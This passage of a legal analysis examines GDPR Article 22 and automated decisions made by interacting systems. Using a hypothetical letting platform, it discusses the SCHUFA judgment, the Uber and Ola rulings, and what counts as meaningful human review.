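# GDPR Article 22 and its limits for contesting automated decisions made by interacting systems

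## What Article 22 says and the single-decision model behind it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts automated decisions made about people without meaningful human involvement. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can generally have a human review it and can contest the result. The EU adopted the regulation in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. The wording of Article 22 fits a case where a bank's computer rejects a loan application, but it fits less well when the computers of several organisations contribute to the outcome.

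Suppose someone applies for a flat through an online letting platform. The platform's software requests a credit score from a credit agency, a fraud flag from a company that screens for false identities, and an income check from a company that reads bank statements. Each company runs its own system on its own data. The software combines the results and sends a refusal without giving a reason. Nobody at the platform has looked at the application. The applicant suspects a mistake somewhere and wants a person to review the application, but doesn't know whom to ask.

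Most of the legal terms for the roles in this story come from Article 4 of the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). The applicant is the data subject, the person whose personal data the companies process. A controller is the person or body that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process the data, and it owes the data subject most of the duties in the GDPR. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The credit score and the fraud flag are therefore profiling, and the income check probably is too.

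The regulation has no term for the arrangement as a whole. This report uses "interacting systems" to mean separate automated systems, often under different controllers, whose outputs feed, trigger or add to one another in producing an outcome for a person. The credit agency's system is upstream of the platform's software, which is downstream because it uses the agency's score.

### The article paragraph by paragraph

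Under Article 22(1), the data subject has a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, interpreted this provision in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, requires three conditions to be met: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and its effect must be legal or similarly significant.

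The condition about effects is the easiest to apply to the flat. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, discussed nearly the same phrase in an earlier EU law and took legal effects to be those that alter or determine someone's rights or duties. A refusal leaves the applicant's rights unchanged. But Bygrave argued that a decision can affect someone significantly even if their situation stays the same, as when none of the job applicants who take a psychometric test receives an offer. Trivial disadvantages do not count, and purely beneficial decisions almost certainly do not either, but losing a possible home is hard to call trivial.

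Under Article 22(2), the rule in paragraph 1 does not apply in three cases. One is when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and "a data controller". A letting platform would have to show that it needs software to refuse people without any human involvement, and convenience alone would probably not make this "necessary". The applicant hoped to sign a lease with a landlord and has no contract with the platform's suppliers, such as the credit agency or the fraud-screening company. The wording does not settle whether those suppliers may rely on the landlord's contract.

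Another exception covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, provided that the same law includes suitable measures to protect the data subject. The regulation's example is the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. The last exception is the data subject's explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, and under Article 7(4) making a service conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not need weighs heavily against the controller. A consent box that everyone must tick before applying for a flat is therefore a weak basis.

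In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to take suitable measures to protect the person. These include at least "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", the right to express a point of view and the right to contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not mention decisions that a law authorises, because that law has to supply its own safeguards. In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that such a law must provide at least the same rights and must also oblige the controller to minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

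Read literally, Article 22(3) oddly gives people the right to contest only lawful automated decisions. If none of the exceptions applies, the decision is unlawful, and the person affected must instead complain of the infringement to a regulator or a court.

Article 22(4) limits the use of sensitive data, which the regulation calls special categories. These include data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Even a decision that falls under an exception may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented to this or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in both cases. So if the income check used disability payments that reveal the applicant's health, the contract exception alone would not make the refusal lawful.

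Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, accompanies Article 22. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, point out that recitals help explain a law's purpose but are not binding by themselves. Recital 71 includes some protections that the article does not. It lists a right to "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", which is missing from paragraph 3, and states that solely automated measures should not concern children, which has no counterpart in Article 22. A data subject cannot base a claim on either sentence alone, but courts do use the recital to interpret the article. The CJEU drew on it for a broad meaning of "decision" and for the safeguards that an authorising law must contain.

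### From a French law to the GDPR

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the rule to a French scandal over SAFARI, a government database meant to combine the state's records on each citizen under a single identifier. A 1976 government bill would have barred fully automated decisions in the courts and the public administration, and parliament extended the bar to private bodies. The legislators were thinking mostly of the future. They had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

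The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), became law in January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis of a decision, and the word "solely" has stayed in the rule ever since. Article 3 went further by giving everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results are used against them, even where no solely automated decision had been made. Under such a provision, the flat applicant could challenge the credit score as well as the refusal.

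The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention had no such rule, and Bygrave found fewer than a handful of national laws that did before 1995. That year the EU adopted the Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. Article 15 of the directive required every member state to grant people a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the right was little used. In 2000, Bygrave still thought fully automated decisions were far from widespread, and a member state could comply by leaving it to each person whether to exercise the right. In *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) judged Article 22 stronger on its face than Article 15 but doubted that it would have much practical effect on automated profiling.

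The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the 1995 rule because it feared that large institutions with extensive data profiles would leave individuals no influence over "decision-making processes within those institutions". It also feared that officials would give too much weight to a machine's apparently objective result. These fears help to explain the rule's shape, since they concern cases where the profile, the decision and the official who might correct it are all inside one organisation.

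Article 22 also follows the single-decision model. It refers to "a decision", human intervention "on the part of the controller", and a right to contest "the decision". Bygrave saw in 2000 that practice might move away from this model. Organisations had mostly assessed people using data collected from them for that purpose, but Bygrave expected organisations to rely increasingly on data already held in third parties' databases, with communication links between many organisations' databases. The letting platform works this way.

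### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Article 22(1) is worded as a "right", so lawyers disagreed for years about what a controller may do before anyone exercises it. Some read the article as a ban, subject to exceptions, on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Others thought a controller may make such decisions until the data subject objects.

Whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right to invoke matters most to people who never complain. Suppose the flat applicant assumes that the landlord preferred another tenant, and moves on. If Article 22 were only a right to invoke, the platform would not have breached it, however many people it had turned away like this. It would only need to have a person decide the applications of those who asked. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the platform needs an exception before its software refuses anyone. Without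 one, a supervisory authority, the national regulator that enforces the GDPR, can fine the platform even if no applicant complains and, as Thouvenin and colleagues note, whether or not the decision did anyone harm. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, adds that it would be unfair to make people find out about an automated decision and then object to it, because the work would fall most heavily on those least able to do it.

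Both readings had good arguments behind them. Thouvenin and colleagues, who read Article 22 as a right that the person must invoke, started from the wording, which confers a right in the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions. Article 22 is also in the chapter on the rights of the data subject. Their best argument came from Articles 13 and 14, which require controllers to tell people about automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". If paragraph 1 is a ban, Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to announce something they may not do, and one would expect a reference to the exceptions in paragraph 2 instead.

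Most scholars read Article 22 as a prohibition, as did the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national regulators. They pointed to the exception for consent. A person who does not mind an automated decision need not exercise a right against it, so the exception makes sense only if the decision is otherwise forbidden. Thouvenin and colleagues conceded that this argument was powerful. Supporters of this reading also cited the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement, which expressly requires member states to prohibit such decisions unless a law authorises them.

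Earlier laws and court rulings did not settle whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right to object. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland had implemented Article 15 of the 1995 Directive as a ban, the United Kingdom as a right to object, and Italy as a mixture of the two. An Austrian court and two Dutch courts had read Article 22 as a prohibition, but none of them explained why. Official guidance could also mix the language of rights and prohibitions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* begins with a right not to be subject to such decisions, then lists the only cases in which automated processing "is permitted".

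The CJEU settled the question in one short paragraph of SCHUFA, holding that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle" that can be infringed even if the data subject does not invoke it. The Court did not work through the arguments about chapter headings and information duties. Mike treats the debate as closed, which is right for anyone applying the current text, but a pending amendment would reword the article.

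Under the ruling, the law protects people even if they haven't objected. To use the safeguards, though, someone still has to ask for human intervention or contest the decision, and an applicant who never learns that software made the decision is unlikely to do either.

### The order of the test

Applying Article 22 means answering a series of questions. If the answer to any of the first three is no, the article does not apply, though the rest of the GDPR still does.

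1. Is there a decision? The platform's refusal is the obvious candidate. Since SCHUFA, the credit score may be one as well.
2. Is the decision solely automated? It is not if someone with the power to change the result really considered the application.
3. Is its effect legal or similarly significant?
4. Does an exception apply? The controller needs a contract that makes the decision necessary, a law that authorises it, or explicit consent, and must also satisfy paragraph 4 if the data are sensitive. Without an exception the decision is unlawful.
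5. What may the person demand? At a minimum this means human intervention, a chance to put their own view, and contestation, along with information about how the decision came about.
6. From whom? Paragraph 3 points to "the controller". For the flat applicant that might be the platform, the landlord, one of the companies that supplied the checks, or several of them at once.

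## The "solely automated" condition and what counts as human involvement

Suppose the letting platform hires someone to review its software's refusals before they go out. If that review counts as human involvement, the refusals are no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply to them. The GDPR doesn't define "solely", and it doesn't mention meaningful human involvement, though newer UK legislation does. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out what kind of review is enough.

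### The regulators' test

The usual starting point is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018), which its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), has endorsed. Under the guidelines, a decision is "based solely" on automated processing if no human is involved in the decision process, but a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated.

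To count as human involvement, a review must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee of the letting platform who must reject everyone with a fraud flag lacks that authority. One who has never learned what the credit score measures, or how often the fraud flag is wrong, lacks the competence. Even a senior employee cannot consider the relevant data if they see only a red or green light beside each name.

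Under the guidelines, a human reviewer may still rely on a software recommendation, provided the reviewer also takes account of other factors. In the guidelines' example of an online loan application, the decision is not solely automated if a human decides whether to lend using a profile that software produced on its own. It is solely automated if an algorithm decides and the applicant gets the answer "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". Because the assessment has to be "prior", a review that follows a complaint comes too late to take the decision outside Article 22, and belongs instead to the safeguards in Article 22(3).

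The guidelines do not specify how long a review must take or how often a genuine reviewer should disagree with the software. An employee who confirms every refusal may be rubber-stamping them, or the software may be making good decisions, and the confirmation rate alone is not enough to tell which. The guidelines do advise controllers to use the data protection impact assessment, a risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing, to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

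The Dutch data protection authority acknowledged in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that there was still no full definition of meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a trade-press article, the authority's draft would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case calls for it. The Spanish authority, AEPD, similarly asks for active participation in its guidance, *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. These descriptions of a good reviewer are clear enough, but evidence is needed to determine whether a particular company has one.

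### The Uber and Ola judgments

Courts in Amsterdam have examined such evidence in cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers and Couriers Union, had asked both companies to explain automated decisions about them. The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of an automated decision at least where Article 22 covers the decision, so the courts had to decide whether the companies' decisions were solely automated.

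One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber acknowledged using software to detect possible fraud, but said that people made the final decision. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's note on the case, reports Uber's account that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and could close an account only if two employees agreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

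Ola did worse before the same court. According to Mike, Ola's software had fined drivers for their performance, and the court treated the fines as sanctions that altered the drivers' contractual rights. The court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had done so, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments, two on Uber and one on Ola, and this time Uber's account of its reviewers failed. According to *April 2023*, a case summary by WageIndicator, which collects information on pay and labour law, Uber had told the drivers that it had deactivated their accounts because they had broken its terms by committing fraud. Nobody at Uber had contacted them in person or heard their side. Uber maintained that one or more members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated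 each case by hand after a fraud signal. The court held that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had warned and temporarily blocked a driver, then talked to the driver before deciding.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that three of the four drivers won. Uber had to give those three access to the personal data behind their deactivations, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and the processing lawful. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database on platform work, records a further ruling against Uber in October 2023, with 584,000 euros in penalty payments.

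The two courts used much the same idea of meaningful intervention but differed over proof. The District Court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference to somebody. Fountain Court (2023), the London barristers' chambers of a lawyer who had advised the drivers' side, also describes the finding as one on the facts. So a remote team that works from fraud signals could still count as human involvement if the company can show what the team did in the individual case.

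The other two judgments dealt with routine decisions. The drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares in advance, and how the companies calculated fraud probability scores. WageIndicator adds that the Ola case also concerned the allocation of rides and the "earning profile" that the company kept on each driver. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note (Metikoš, 2023), reports that the court granted most of the requests. The court also limited the right to an explanation to decisions that Article 22 covers, so in granting those requests it treated most of the decisions at issue as solely automated and significant, even though no single ride or fare matters as much as losing an account.

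### The 2026 fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for account deactivations between 2018 and 2022 that it found had involved no human. The case began in France, where a human rights organisation complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the deactivations were temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and suspensions or permanent removals for low customer ratings. Passengers gave those ratings, but they did not decide whether a driver should lose the account.

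The authority also took a stricter view of temporary suspensions than the District Court had in 2021. The court considered them reversible and therefore not serious enough for Article 22, but the authority stressed that drivers can't earn anything through Uber while their accounts are blocked.

Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters reporting in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. The authority found that software had permanently removed some low-rated drivers, so the appeal may depend on the kind of evidence that Uber lacked in 2023.

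A pending 2026 collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, could extend the argument from deactivation to everyday work. The foundation bringing the claim alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without meaningful human intervention.

### Humans elsewhere in the process

Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the software's output, while Foodinho, a food-delivery company in Italy, argued that its employees had set the software's parameters. The Italian data protection authority rejected Foodinho's argument in June 2021 because the software, once running, applied those parameters to riders without anyone looking at individual cases. If setting parameters counted as human involvement, Article 22 would cover almost nothing, since people write or configure all software at some stage.

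The same authority also applied Article 22 to Deliveroo, whose software ranked riders and so determined who could get the busiest delivery slots. No single slot was decisive, but the ranking affected riders' earnings over time.

In a Portuguese case from May 2021, a university wanted to use exam software that analysed students' biometric patterns through their webcams and scored each student's likelihood of cheating. Professors would then decide whether to investigate, which the university argued left the decision with them. The Portuguese authority disagreed because the professors had no guidance on what the scores meant and no criteria for acting on them. It reasoned that they might therefore confirm the system's results as a rule. Mike regards this as the important part of the decision, arguing that someone who has no basis for departing from the software's result cannot act as a check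 on it, even with full authority to do so.

Counsellors at the Austrian public employment service also used an algorithm's output to allocate support. The system, known as AMAS, predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work from factors such as age, gender, education, caring duties and health, and sorted the jobseekers into three groups. Most of the intensive help went to the middle group, and people with poor predicted chances got less. The Austrian data protection authority found the processing unlawful, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned that finding. According to Mike, the court relied on a public-interest justification in statute.

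That ruling came before SCHUFA, so it does not settle how a court would now treat a counsellor who follows the classification. A counsellor can talk to the jobseeker and may learn things the algorithm left out, which is more than Uber's risk team did. But a counsellor with many clients and limited support to give has good reason to accept a label already in the file. Mike adds that the label stays on record and may affect the person's later dealings with connected systems, where it will be read by officials who were not at the meeting.

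In some cases regulators have found enough human involvement to take decisions outside Article 22. The Spanish authority reached this conclusion about the bank CaixaBank in January 2021, because employees used customer profiles but exercised their own judgment on credit and prices. In 2022 it reached a similar result for the dating app Grindr, whose staff looked at automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts. Mike doubts that such findings are safe for large platforms, where moderation can involve millions of items a day and may leave little time for independent judgment. Grindr's reviewers would also have to meet the Portuguese standard, which requires guidelines for interpreting the signals and a real opportunity to depart from them.

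Legal scholars have tried to derive a common test from these rulings. In a version that Mike attributes to Ljubiša Metikoš and Jef Ausloos, a reviewer must be able to understand the automated output, have the power to hear the person affected, and be able to reach a different conclusion. The regulators' guidelines do not mention hearing the person, but it makes sense as evidence of human involvement because a reviewer who hears from the driver has at least one source of information that the fraud software did not.

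### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with the right powers may trust the software's suggestions more than they deserve, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) draws on research in medicine, the military, recruitment and public administration, and the problem was familiar in aviation long before that. Researchers mostly explain it as a matter of attention. The causes they have identified include tiredness, heavy workloads, complex tasks, poor training, the way a screen presents information, and whether the reviewer has to answer for the result.

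Because automation bias has so many causes, its rate in one experiment is a poor guide to its rate in a different workplace. A doctor checking a diagnosis on a quiet morning works under very different conditions from a letting agent with hundreds of refusals to clear by five o'clock. Laux and Ruschemeier also mention the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. They note that researchers do not yet understand well how the biases interact. The research therefore justifies distrusting a nominal reviewer, but not assuming that every reviewer simply follows the machine.

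Automation bias is also hard to prove after the event. One decision is rarely enough, since the reviewer may have agreed with the software for good reasons. Researchers usually need many decisions made under experimental conditions, and recreating a company's review process that way would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical route for now. An expert could examine the training and instructions that reviewers received, and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. If a platform's log shows that an employee confirmed forty refusals in two minutes, an expert could infer inattention without an experiment.

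There may also be no agreed right answer to compare the reviewer's decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from recruitment, where software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the software supplier's fairness threshold of 80%. A reviewer who looks at the candidates may still judge the selection fair. That could be automation bias, or the reviewer could disagree with the supplier about what fairness requires.

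### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets its own human oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for credit scoring and recruitment. Under Article 14, the provider that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements look much like the regulators' test under Article 22, so a company that meets them might well conclude that its decisions are no longer solely automated.

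Laux and Ruschemeier argue that complying with the AI Act's human oversight duties does not by itself take a decision outside Article 22. On their reading of SCHUFA, a decision can fall under Article 22 if it rests decisively on an earlier automated result, even where the person responsible has both the formal and the practical power to decide otherwise. The AI Act's duties concern how a system is designed and who is chosen to oversee it, whereas Article 22 concerns how a particular decision was made. A company could buy well-designed software, train its staff and warn them about automation bias, and its reviewers might still follow the score in nearly every case.

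The EU's data protection bodies were more optimistic in a 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, suggesting that qualified human oversight could help ensure respect for Article 22. The two positions are compatible because good oversight can be evidence that a human made the decision, without proving it.

Claudio Sarra, whose argument Mike recounts, sees the opposite danger. If courts do accept AI Act oversight as meaningful human involvement, a controller that complies with the AI Act would take its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The people affected would lose their GDPR rights to human intervention and contestation, and would be left with a narrower right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. To avoid this, Sarra would accept only a specific, traceable intervention that determined the outcome of the individual decision. General monitoring would not be enough, and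 the controller would have to prove what the human did.

Sarra seems right to emphasize the individual decision and to put the burden of proof on the controller, which holds the records. But requiring that the intervention determined the outcome goes too far if it means the human must have changed the result. A reviewer who reads an application carefully and agrees with the software's result has still made a decision. The controller should only have to show that the reviewer seriously considered the case and could have decided differently.

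### The incentive to add a reviewer

Article 22 has no intermediate category, so a decision that narrowly fails the "solely automated" condition gets none of the article's protection, including paragraph 4's limits on using sensitive data. On the Amsterdam court's reading, the person also loses the right to an explanation of the logic. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. The Austrian data protection authority read that right more broadly in 2020 and granted a request even though the decision was not fully automated.

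So a controller has an incentive to add a reviewer who changes very little. If the letting platform refused 3,000 applications a week and assigned them all to one employee who worked 37.5 hours, the employee would have 45 seconds for each application, without breaks. If this counted as meaningful involvement, the platform could refuse people without relying on any of the exceptions and would no longer owe them a human review on request. The applicants would be better off without the employee, because the platform would then have to give anyone who contested a refusal a proper human review.

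The standard reply is that the law looks at substance. The 2017 guidelines expressly rule out fabricated human involvement, and the Court of Appeal did not treat the mere existence of Uber's risk team as enough. An employee with 45 seconds per case would probably fail the same test. A controller that adds a reviewer must also still comply with the rest of the GDPR. CaixaBank won its argument on Article 22 but still had to pay six million euros because it had not told customers enough about the profiles and had relied on invalid consent. The all-or-nothing condition also has some merit because it rewards companies that pay people to review decisions properly.

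The reply is correct about the law, but it depends on someone testing the company's claim. The applicant sees only a refusal, perhaps with an employee's name at the bottom. How long that employee spent on the case is recorded, if anywhere, in the platform's own files. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. Uber's drivers had the support of a union and lawyers, but they still lost on this point at first instance before winning on appeal two years later. A controller that expects few such challenges may see a nominal reviewer as inexpensive protection against Article 22 claims.

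Putting the burden of proof on the controller would reduce the problem but not remove it. The controller would need records of what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and how often reviewers departed from the software's result. But someone would still have to ask for these records, and a person who believes a human turned them down has little reason to.

### A reviewer at the end of a chain

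So far the reviewer and the software have mostly belonged to the same organisation. At the letting platform, the employee might see a credit score of 540, a fraud flag marked "high", an income check marked "insufficient" and a recommendation to refuse. If the fraud-screening company has confused the applicant with somebody of the same name, even a well-trained employee with plenty of time and the authority to approve anyone has no way of knowing. The mistake is in another company's records, and only the flag has reached the platform.

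The regulators' test gives no clear answer here, because it requires the reviewer to consider "all the relevant data" without specifying whether these include the bank records and identity data behind the outputs that the platform received. If they don't, the employee's review is meaningful and the refusal falls outside Article 22, although no human has checked the part that went wrong. If they do, hardly any reviewer at the end of a chain would qualify, since suppliers rarely hand over everything their systems used and may have legal or commercial reasons not to. The guidelines' example of a bank employee who considers a credit score before granting a mortgage suggests that a reviewer need not redo the credit agency's work, but it does not cover a score that the employee has no means of questioning.

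The Portuguese decision offers a middle way. The professors there could not assess the cheating scores because they did not know how to interpret them, and the same reasoning could apply to a letting agent faced with another company's fraud flag. On this approach, the platform would not need the supplier's full data, but it would need to know what the flag means and how often it is wrong. The employee would also need some way to check the flag, such as asking the applicant for identity documents or putting a question to the supplier. An employee with no way to check the flag can only trust it or ignore it, and most employers would not want a fraud warning ignored.

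Outputs from several systems can also make a weak case look strong. If the credit agency and the fraud-screening company hold the same wrong address for the applicant, the employee sees two warnings from separate companies and may take them as independent confirmation, even though both result from the same error.

Such chains also exist within single companies. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023), whose title misdescribes a judgment about data rights, notes that fraud scores and earnings profiles fed into the automated allocation of work and pay. If a manager had reviewed the allocation of rides each evening, the fraud scores would already have shaped the list. But a court could at least order the company to explain both steps. When the score comes from another organisation, the reviewer's employer may not know how that organisation produced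 it, and a log of the reviewer's working time will not show this.

Even if the platform's employee counts as meaningfully involved, the applicant can still argue that one of the earlier outputs was itself a solely automated decision. No one at the credit agency looked at the score, and no one at the company that raised the fraud flag looked at the flag.

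## Finding the decision in a chain of systems

Who has to comply with Article 22 depends on which step in the chain counts as a decision. If the platform's refusal is the only decision, and an employee really considered the application, the article applies to nobody. If the credit score is also a decision, the credit agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) before it scores anyone, and the applicant has rights against the agency as well as the platform.

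The GDPR does not define "decision", and ordinary usage doesn't help much. Suppose 200 people apply for the flat. The credit agency gives one of them a score of 540, and the fraud-screening company marks the same person "high". The platform's software then ranks this applicant 38th and sends the top ten to the landlord, who picks a tenant. One could say that the agency decided this person was a poor risk, that the screening company decided they were suspicious, that the software decided to leave them out, or that the landlord decided to let the flat to someone else.

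Bygrave suggested that deciding about a person ordinarily means adopting a particular attitude, opinion or stance towards them, and distinguished this from stages that prepare or support a decision. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, call this a sound starting point but not conclusive. A fraud flag fits both descriptions, because it expresses a stance towards the applicant and prepares somebody else's refusal.

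### Five complications

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) describe five complications that arise when profiling has several stages, some automated and some manual. The letting platform can illustrate all five.

The platform might fully automate decisions for only some applicants. For example, its employees might read every application with a credit score above 450 while its software refuses the rest at once. A regulator looking at the platform as a whole might find plenty of human involvement, because most applicants get a human assessment, but the rest get none. Article 22 gives its right to each data subject, so it makes sense to apply the "solely automated" condition person by person. This requires knowing whether employees or software handled each application.

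It can also be unclear, as in the shortlist example, which system made the decision. The answer determines when the decision was made and which data it used. For example, a credit agency may have calculated its score on Monday from last year's address, while the platform refused the applicant on Friday using a corrected address.

It is also unclear whether significance depends on potential or realised effects. Suppose a screening company mistakenly gives two people the same fraud flag. One loses a flat because of it. The other owns a house, applies for nothing and never hears of the flag. The company made a significant decision about both people if potential effects count, but only about the first if effects must be realised. Realised effects seem a natural test when someone complains, but they are an awkward test for a prohibition, because the company has to know whether it may issue the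 flag before anyone has used it.

Automation early in the chain can also rule out outcomes that a human might have chosen later. The landlord may interview all ten people on the shortlist and choose carefully, but this does not help the 190 applicants the software had already removed.

Finally, focusing on the last step can distract from earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, considered this perhaps the most significant of the five, because earlier automated decisions shape the options the final decision-maker sees. Her example is software that estimates how much a person is willing to pay. If a letting agent uses such an estimate to set a deposit, an investigator could question the agent, find a genuine human decision and never examine the estimate.

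Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. Two years later, the CJEU heard one such case.

### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA, gave the CJEU its first opportunity to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA is a private German company that tells its business customers how likely a person is to do something in future, such as repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did.

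A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the personal data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the contractual decisions, an answer that any upstream supplier could give.

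OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who in June 2020 declined to order SCHUFA to do more. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the automated calculation of a score is already an Article 22 decision if the agency sends the score to another controller that "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court was inclined to say yes, since the score normally determined whether and how a lender would contract with someone.

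The CJEU agreed. It reasoned that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and that recital 71 counts a "measure" as a decision. The concept of a "decision" was therefore broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability. The Court dealt with the "solely automated" condition in a few lines, because everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the question referred to the Court described the calculation as automated.

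For the condition about effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected the consumer at least significantly. The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

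The Court reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory act, the agency could calculate it without meeting any of Article 22's requirements, even though lenders would act on it almost automatically. The applicant could not demand an explanation of the logic from the agency, because the agency would have made no automated decision. The bank might owe an explanation but would generally be unable to give one, because it would not know how the agency had calculated the score. With three parties involved, the Court saw a risk that Article 22 would be circumvented and a gap in legal protection.

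So an agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores needs an exception. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the existing provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

Mike also credits SCHUFA with holding that commercial secrecy does not override a person's rights and that nominal human review is not enough. Both positions are sensible, and other rulings support them, but the CJEU decided neither in this case. It reported SCHUFA's reliance on trade secrecy without ruling on it, and it did not consider what the lender's staff had done with the score.

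Davis and Schwemer had argued for a similar reading a few months earlier and responded to the obvious objection to it. If Article 22 can apply even where a human makes a meaningful decision at the end, the word "solely" seems redundant, and courts try not to interpret laws in ways that make words redundant. Davis and Schwemer replied that the human's decision falls outside the article, but any automated decision that came before it is a separate decision and is solely automated. They also thought their reading would spare courts from asking whether human involvement was meaningful, because a court could look at how much the automated step affected the person. This seems optimistic, because to find out how strongly a lender draws on a score, a court has to find out what the lender's employees do with it. That takes much the same evidence as the Amsterdam courts needed about Uber's risk team.

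Under the "draws strongly" test, whether a supplier has made an Article 22 decision depends on how the recipient uses its score. If an agency sends the same score, calculated in the same way, to a bank that follows it and to a bank that barely looks at it, the agency has made an Article 22 decision only in the first case. It may not know how each bank uses the score.

### The test in national courts

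German courts usually ask whether a lender relied *maßgeblich*, roughly "decisively", on a score. They soon disagreed about who had to prove that reliance.

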